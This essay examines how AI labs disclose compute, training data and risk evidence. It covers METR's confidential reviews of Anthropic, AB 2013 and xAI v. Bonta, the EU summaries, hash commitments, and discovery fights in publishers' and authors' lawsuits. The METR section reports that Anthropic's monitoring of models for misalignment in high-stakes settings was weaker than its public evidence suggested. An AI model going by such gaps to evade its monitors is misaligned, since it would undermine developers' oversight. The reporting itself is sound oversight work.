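Labs used to publish more. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and gave a breakdown of its training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important one at the time.

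A lab that learns how much data a rival used, and in what mixture, can skip some expensive experiments. Since 2023 this has also become a safety argument against publishing such details, because some people in the labs want AI development to slow down and publication would speed it up everywhere.

Security is a good reason to hide some things, such as X's instructions for detecting spam or how a lab protects its weights, but a weaker reason to hide how many weights a model has.

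Legal risk gives labs another reason to say little about their data, because a list of sources may give plaintiffs evidence. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about authors' books.

None of these reasons is a strong argument against publishing a properly made commitment, which would not help a competitor or a thief. Some labs may still not want to reveal how often they change a model, or to be held in court to their first account of the training data.

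When labs publish little about their models, outsiders make estimates. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes a way to roughly estimate a model's number of weights by testing it on obscure facts. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. Shankar warns that there is little public information to check these estimates against.

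### A rare figure for training compute

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed a little of this information, prompted by a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In November he had published a chart of *pretraining loss* for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

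Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own chart. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that labs rarely share this kind of data. The two charts are hard to compare because each lab measures loss on its own texts and in its own units. Kaplan said only the shapes of the curves can be compared, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

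In the same post, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. 100,000 H100 chips would take about a month to do 10²⁶ operations if each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second.

Readers immediately argued about what the statement covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Readers therefore still can't tell whether the figure applies to a particular model.

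The figure could matter for policy because some proposed international agreements would monitor only the largest groups of chips, assuming that nobody can build a dangerous model without one. If leading models need less compute than people thought, more organizations could train one unnoticed, as backslashN worries. The number 10²⁶ also appears in SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that many operations.

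There is no particular reason to think the statement is false. Many Anthropic employees must know roughly how much compute the company uses, and one of them could expose a false claim. But a company may want to look efficient, and outsiders can't calculate the compute themselves without knowing the number of weights, the number of tokens and details of the reinforcement learning.

### What METR could read and the public could not

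A lab can also show the evidence to an outsider who promises to keep it secret. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, has done several such reviews.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July 2026 and assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings. The report also describes how Anthropic monitors models its own staff use.

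Anthropic removed some material from the public version of its risk report, so readers could not be sure how representative the rest was. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet. His view was moderately positive, provided that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, which they attributed mainly to the models not yet being capable enough. They did not consider the report adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Some examples that the public could not see made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was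 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version would have overestimated how good the monitoring was and had no way to discover the mistake. The review corrected that impression without publishing the examples.

The reviewers, however, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They could compare Anthropic's public statements with that report, but couldn't check either against Anthropic's computers. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

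### More access, more redactions

METR had better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October, it received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and spoke with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

The public and private versions of the August report gave noticeably different impressions of the speedup:

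- In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.
- METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

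The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, but a reader could take "not yet 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. This fits Kaplan's statement but doesn't confirm it, since compute can grow slowly and still exceed 10²⁶.

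Readers can't examine most of the evidence for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

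### How independent is the reviewer?

The value of a confidential review depends on the reviewer, and METR has critics. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a company might not be allowed to audit it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

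The terms of METR's work vary. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not pay for this work, which removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill to get access for future evaluations.

METR's published disagreements are evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic tells it, but they don't show how much it would find if a lab tried to mislead it. Gyges is right that voluntary access is fragile, and only a law or a binding contract could fix that.

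Anthropic has promised to bring in evaluators from several organizations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes giving them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would monitor figures the company publishes, including how it divides its computing power among different kinds of work. Using several evaluators would reduce the influence of any one person's friendships.

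Other labs have also let METR see confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI did not take part.

### What it takes to check a compute figure

Training compute is a good example of how much easier checking becomes when a developer publishes everything. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Open-1B, Gensyn's replayable model, has 1.6 billion weights and saw 400 billion tokens:

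6 × 1.6 billion × 400 billion = 3.84 × 10²¹ operations

Anyone can count the weights in the downloaded file and the tokens in the published data, then replay some of the training steps. The result is about 1/26,000 of 10²⁶.

| | Unsupported statement | Statement reviewed in confidence | Statement anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Kaplan's figure for Claude | METR's judgment of Anthropic's monitoring | Open-1B's training compute |
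| Who could find a mistake | Anthropic's staff | METR, if Anthropic shows it the right evidence | Anyone with the skill and computing power |
| What readers must trust | Anthropic | METR, and Anthropic's choice of what to show | The method of checking |
| What the developer gives up | Almost nothing | Some secrets, to a few people | The weights, data and code |

Anthropic could move its compute figure from the first column to the second without revealing any more to competitors. It could publish a commitment to the exact number of operations for each model, and METR could compare the numbers with training records and report whether they match. Once a model is too old to be worth copying, Anthropic could open its commitment, and everyone could see whether outside estimates had been too high and by how much.

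## California's training-data law and xAI's challenge to it

Anthropic chose to publish its compute figure, but developers have less choice about disclosing their training data. Since January 1, 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required them to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The European Union has a similar rule. xAI (now SpaceXAI), the maker of Grok, has sued to block the California law, and an appeals court heard the case in November 2026.

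### What developers have to publish

The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones. A developer must post the summary on its own website before releasing a system or a substantial modification of one, such as a retrained version. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that small companies and open-weight models get no general exemption. The law exempts only systems used solely for security, for flying aircraft, or for defense and national security by federal agencies. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that substantially modify someone else's model to check whether the law applies to them.

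Section 3111 of the California Civil Code calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Developers have to cover 12 topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. how many data points there are, which can be a range
4. what kinds of data points they are
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
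7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Developers don't have to publish a list of works or a hash of the data, and nobody has to audit the summary. The law also doesn't define "high-level".

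The wording was a compromise. According to Shen and colleagues, the bill originally required "a description" of the datasets. Its supporters wanted Californians to know what they were buying, and unions wanted workers to know what data had been used to train software that might evaluate them. Industry groups objected that the details would help competitors. Lawmakers then reduced the description to a high-level summary and let developers give dataset sizes as ranges.

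### What the labs posted

OpenAI covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Anthropic's statement is longer, and Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes much of it. The two companies handled some of the topics like this:

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
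| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" |
| Consumer information | Data "may include" it | Data "may include" it, "to the extent such information is present" in the sources |
| Dates of collection | Since "approximately 2018" | For public data, see each model's system card |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

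Johnston thinks "billions" is too low by a factor of 10,000 to a million. Anthropic's EU filing for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), supports the low end of that range, reporting more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. "Billions" is technically true, since 10 trillion is 10,000 billion, but few readers would guess the real size from it. Johnston also followed the reference to the system cards, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest public model, did not contain the collection dates.

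OpenAI's dates are more definite but puzzling. The company wrote that it first used its datasets in 2021, even though it released GPT-3 in 2020. It may have counted only systems that the law covers.

Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube. Shen and colleagues quote it as saying that some datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wrote only "may include". Google also wrote "may" about copyright. xAI posted a statement despite its lawsuit, and Popular AI reports that this statement, too, names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

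Johnston and Shen et al. both rate Anthropic's statement as the most detailed of those they compared, but Johnston argues that it falls short of the legal minimum. He also suspects that an AI wrote it, partly because an AI detector flagged the whole text and the file's title began with "[DRAFT]". AI authorship would matter little if someone at Anthropic had checked the text against the company's records, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did.

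A novelist who reads all four statements learns only that her books may be in the data, which is probably not new information to her. Goodwin expects other developers to model their summaries on OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### xAI's arguments

xAI sued in federal court in December 2025. The case is called *xAI v. Bonta*, after Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

xAI first argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

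*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds some strength in xAI's argument. California passed the law in 2024 and applied it to systems released since 2022, so developers may have reasonably believed when they collected their data that they could keep the details secret. But xAI has to show that compliance would reveal something valuable, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty.

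xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts usually allow governments to require "purely factual" and uncontroversial statements about a product. xAI wants a much tougher test, *strict scrutiny*, under which California would have to show a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between the two. According to xAI, lawmakers acted partly out of concern about biased AI, which is a controversial subject. Sokhansanj replies that the law doesn't require companies to report on bias. However, California has since argued in court that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from, which gives xAI's point a little more support.

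Finally, xAI calls the law too vague. Developers must publish a summary that covers topics "including, but not limited to" the 12 on the list, but the law doesn't specify how detailed it must be. A company could post a short summary in good faith and learn only from a lawsuit that it needed more detail.

California replies that the law requires plain facts about a product, much as other laws do. Its lawyers say the summaries help people compare systems, and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

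Each side's best argument depends on how much detail the law requires. If a few general paragraphs are enough, xAI has no secret to lose, but the summaries can hardly help anyone choose between Grok and ChatGPT. If the law requires real detail, customers learn more, but so do xAI's rivals, and xAI argues in its complaint that those rivals would benefit more than consumers. Judging by the statements posted so far, both the trade-secret claim and the claim that the law informs the public look weak.

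### The courts so far

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries likely to be *commercial speech*, which the government can regulate more freely than political speech. He therefore applied *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important public interest instead of a compelling one. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, based on the limited evidence so far. He later paused the case while xAI appealed.

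The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is difficult for California because consumers might find almost any fact about a product useful. By November 28 the court had not published a decision. The court is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily for xAI, so the constitutional questions could take much longer. Meanwhile, developers still have to publish the information the law requires.

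The judges in xAI's case could allow the law's requirements on some of the 12 topics and block others. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports a split ruling, also from November, on other California disclosure rules. The court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change.

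Sokhansanj writes that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also threaten California's AI safety law (SB 53), New York's similar RAISE Act, and many ordinary rules about financial, environmental and health disclosures. A ruling on trade secrets would probably do less damage to SB 53, because that law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

### From a description to the data itself

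Shen and colleagues divide data disclosure into five levels. Comparing them with California's law shows why it helps the novelist so little:

| Level | What the developer provides | Required by AB 2013? | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Facts about the datasets | Yes, in general terms | Does the data include personal information? |
| 1b | Facts about how the developer got the data | Partly | Did the developer license any of it? |
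| 2a | A yes or no for a particular document | No | Is this novel in the data? |
| 2b | A sample of the data | No | Does the data represent people like me? |
| 2c | All the data | No | Could someone else repeat the training? |

The novelist needs level 2a, but in January 2026 Shen and colleagues found no policy that required it. They call this mismatch between a law's aims and the content it requires the *specification gap*. California lawmakers have discussed going further. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025), a lawyer for OpenAI urged them in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

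Even useful facts may not change what companies do. A customer can avoid a model trained on copyrighted news only if there is a good alternative, and every model that writes news well may need such data. Shen and colleagues therefore think the summaries would be more useful to journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could interpret them for everyone else.

Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that developers can publish what is in a dataset and still hide the practices, standards and reasons behind it. For example, a developer could disclose that it filtered web pages for quality without explaining how it judged quality.

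### Why a vague summary is a safe choice

AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The attorney general would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. As of January 2026, he had not issued guidance or taken action against anyone under AB 2013, according to Sokhansanj. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law, Popular AI reports.

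Individuals can also sue, but according to Shen and colleagues, only if they lost money because a developer failed to disclose something. Showing that the developer used their work isn't enough. They also can't collect the penalties, so the novelist would do better to sue for copyright infringement. A frank summary might help her do that, so a developer has a good reason to write a vague one and risk the fine.

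Advocates of data disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues describe how poorly US regulators have enforced the rules for those labels. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders against misleading labels. Training data is even harder to check, because a laboratory can't buy a copy of OpenAI's dataset and test it as it would a bottle of juice.

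Labels can also become less informative when companies word them cautiously. After the United States required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. Similarly, a developer can safely write that its training data "may include copyrighted material" whether the data contains one copyrighted book or ten million.

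### The European version

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data, but developers have to fill in a standard form. The European Commission published the six-page template in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, give these dates:

- **August 2, 2025:** Developers must publish a summary for each new general-purpose model.
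- **August 2, 2026:** The Commission can start to enforce the rule.
- **August 2, 2027:** Developers must have published summaries for models released before the rule took effect.

For most of the first year, few companies complied. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated July 29 and 30, days before enforcement began. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. There is no central registry, so the researchers may have missed some summaries.

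OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more informative than its California statement. It covers a single model, names Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages) as a source, and lists three older GPT models that produced synthetic data. But the form accepts very broad size ranges. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, which could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

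OpenAI's two documents also give start dates for data collection that are hard to reconcile. In the California document, the company wrote that it began collecting data in about 2018. In the EU form, it gave the period of its web crawling as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026", although OpenAI was founded in 2015. The earlier date may come from archives that somebody else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in the form.

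The template also requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI listed only types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5, and added that the data included domains "such as .com, .org, and .net". The one new fact the novelist learns from Anthropic's form is that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts". Johnston had criticized the company for leaving its scanning of printed books out of the California statement.

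The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 got C and D+, Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, and Grok 4.5 got C for both. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, got A and A+. These grades measure how clear and complete the summaries are. Neither the researchers nor other outsiders can check whether a closed lab's answers are true.

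Regulators can demand more. Blankvoort and colleagues note that developers meet most of their duties under the AI Act through confidential documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that hadn't published a summary.

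Companies that repeatedly fail to answer risk a fine. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A large lab would take these measures much more seriously than a $2,500 penalty.

### Could a commitment make the summaries checkable?

The EU's documentation form already has a field for a hash of the model. Regulators could add another for a commitment to the training data. The developer would build a Merkle tree from all its documents, including each one's source and date, and file the root along with its summary of the data. The public would learn nothing new, but the developer could no longer change the data unnoticed.

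The regulator could then choose positions in the tree at random and ask to see the documents there. Suppose a developer states that its billion documents include no medical records, when a million of them (0.1%) are. The chance that 3,000 random documents contain none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the regulator would probably discover the false statement. But if the novelist's book is one of the billion documents, the chance of finding it this way is three in a million, so somebody would have to search the whole set on her behalf.

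Some of California's 12 topics would be much easier to check than others:

| What the developer states | Could a regulator check it against the committed data? |
|---|---|
| How much data there is, and of what kinds | Yes, from the number of entries and a random sample |
| Whether it includes personal information | Usually, unless such information is very rare |
| When the developer first used it | Only partly, since the filing date shows just that the data existed by then |
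| Whether the developer bought or licensed it | No, the regulator would need to see contracts |

The developer could also leave its pirated books out of the commitment, or add a large amount of harmless text it never trained on to make medical records a smaller share of the total. To catch either, a regulator would need a record of the training run itself, such as a Training Witnesses certificate.

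A plan like this would avoid much of the dispute in *xAI v. Bonta*. Sokhansanj notes that filing information with a regulator generally raises fewer trade-secret problems than publishing it. The company would still have to trust officials not to leak the documents they sampled.

Officials would also have to do the checking, and Shen and colleagues doubt they could, since government agencies have few AI experts and even the FDA, with its many scientists, can't verify most food labels. The AI Office has at least appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models. According to Mätzler, it has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely to reveal that a developer left a dataset out of its commitment.

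## Disputed claims about training data: courts and scientific credit

A lawsuit can also show whether a developer's account of its data is true. In the United States, each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called *discovery*, and witnesses answer questions under oath. Publishers and authors have used these procedures against OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientists who raised questions in autumn 2026 about their unpublished work have had little evidence beyond the labs' own statements.

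### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of copying millions of articles to train its models. OpenAI's main defense is *fair use*, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. In February 2024 the Times asked for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the newspaper inspect the data instead.

The publishers' account of the inspection comes from a July 2026 court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times, the Daily News and the Intercept. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently. It proposed a *sandbox*, a tightly controlled setup in a single room in San Francisco, where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The court ordered OpenAI to set it up. According to the publishers,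 several things then went wrong:

- In the first week alone, nearly a dozen disruptions interrupted their work.
- OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied, and shut down searches that were still running.
- In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines.

eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* cites court documents in which the publishers said they had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different explanation. The Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and this change wiped the folders on a temporary drive where the Times should not have been keeping its results. OpenAI writes that no actual data disappeared and that the Times only had to run its searches again. Whoever is right, the publishers had to store their evidence on a computer that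 their opponent controlled.

The publishers now argue that much of this work was unnecessary. They accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had already searched for their articles, in a project called Giraffe, and say an OpenAI witness admitted this under oath in April 2026. The public version of their filing blacks out most of his testimony, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

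### What ChatGPT's replies revealed

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles. A word-for-word copy can be good evidence that a model trained on a text, although ChatGPT can also look up articles online while it answers. OpenAI handed over a sample of 20 million conversations after making 19 billion redactions, and the court called the result "unusable". OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records from before it added a filter against word-for-word copying.

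OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The publishers object that the sample is skewed, because OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and replaced about a tenth of the ones the publishers had selected.

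In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions, including fair use, without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were still waiting for his ruling on November 2. After almost three years, the public has learned little about the data itself, though it has learned a lot about the dispute.

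If OpenAI had made a dated commitment before the lawsuit by depositing the hashes of all its training documents with a third party, part of the search would have been much easier. For a billion documents, the list would take up 32 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer could quickly search it for the 10.8 million works in the case. The publishers could also have checked whether the data in the San Francisco room matched the commitment.

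However, a match requires identical text. Developers usually strip menus and advertisements from web pages before training, so the publishers would have had to run OpenAI's own cleaning program on a saved copy of each page. Matches also wouldn't establish whether the copying was fair use.

A deposited list of hashes could still be useful after the developer had deleted the data. Authors who are suing OpenAI want to know why it deleted datasets of pirated books, and in November 2025 a judge ordered the company's lawyers to share their internal messages about the deletion, Law360 reports. With a full list of hashes, rather than only a Merkle root, the plaintiffs could hash another copy of a deleted file and check whether the hash is on the list.

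### Where Anthropic got its books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* revealed much more about where a lab's data came from. Three writers, including Andrea Bartz, sued the company over its use of their books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, from June 2025, describes how Anthropic built a central library of "all the books in the world" to keep "forever". It got them in several ways:

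- In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. He knew they were pirated, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in infoDOCKET's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025).
- The company took at least five million copies from LibGen, a pirate site, as Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025) notes.
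- In July 2022 it downloaded at least two million more from a copy of another pirate site, Z-Library. The *Order on Class Certification* quotes an employee's reaction to the news that the files were available: "zlibrary my beloved".
- It also bought printed books in bulk, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages.

The data summaries that California and the EU require contain nothing so specific. The authors' lawyers got these facts from internal messages and other company records.

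Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In September 2025, before any trial over those copies, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The Machine Herald (2026) reports that the settlement covers about 500,000 books, which works out to about $3,000 each. Because the case settled, no higher court has reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

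A commitment to the training data would not have shown whether Anthropic kept pirated books in its library, the issue that cost the company so much money. Anthropic chose only some of the books in its library for training, so a pirated book could be in the library but not in the training data. The company also bought copies of some books it had already pirated. Once both copies are plain text, it may be hard to tell which one the model trained on.

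A commitment to the original files would have been more useful, because every copy of the same pirated file has the same hash. Even then, a court would need download logs and receipts to establish how the company got each book. The novelist may now suspect that Anthropic had a pirated copy of her book, but she still can't tell whether Claude trained on it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

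Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using the same general approach on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. The main dates come from Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026):

- **August 15:** Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force.
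- **August 28:** OpenAI begins training a new internal model.
- **September 1:** OpenAI hears rumors that somebody has solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones.
- **September 5:** The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof.
- **September 6:** OpenAI talks to Buckmaster about how to announce the results.

Buckmaster said that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying to use a smooth outside force, so the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" to him. He had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He said he asked twice whether the model had trained on them and got no answer to that question. But he wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything". He has called for an independent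 investigation.

OpenAI agrees that the rumor prompted its effort, and says it later realized the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication. It says that it gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, with and without an outside force, and that its agents first solved a version of the Euler problem that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not. OpenAI recognizes that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

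The method also has a public source. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had already suggested, and that OpenAI's paper cites them. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Similarities between the proofs therefore don't show that one team got its ideas from the other.

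OpenAI made two statements about Buckmaster's drafts. On September 8 it wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The next day it told the Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

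Both statements may be true, because the later one covers only Buckmaster's prompts from two months. Those months include the August breakthrough, but Buckmaster said the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

With a commitment to the training data, an auditor could have tested the second statement by hashing Buckmaster's drafts, which he has, and looking for matches. But the hashes would not have matched if OpenAI had removed names or reformatted the text before training. OpenAI's model was also still in training during the search, and the company switched its agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI would therefore have needed a dated commitment for each version, covering everything that version had trained on by that date.

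### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic faced a similar question that month. It announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude.

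Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, as The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*.

Anthropic said it trained Claude 4 partly on data from consenting users, so it matters which model and users the reply covers. Anthropic's records should show which model the agents used and whether the Copenhagen team had agreed to let the company train on its conversations.

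A complete commitment could show whether those exact conversations were in the training data. It couldn't test Mestre's own explanation, because a biologist can steer a search by choosing a database or by asking the agents to look again at a promising result. Those choices would be in the instructions and transcripts of the 21-hour run. Two groups can also find the same pattern independently if they search the same public DNA data.

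### Which records would help

In both scientific disputes, information could have reached the lab's system in several ways, and each would leave different evidence:

| Possible explanation | Would a commitment to the training data reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on an exact draft or conversation | Yes, if the commitment covers all the data | A record of the training run |
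| The model trained on a reworded version | Probably not | A search of the data by an independent expert |
| An employee read the users' conversations | No | Access logs |
| An employee heard about the work from someone else | No | Internal messages and interviews |
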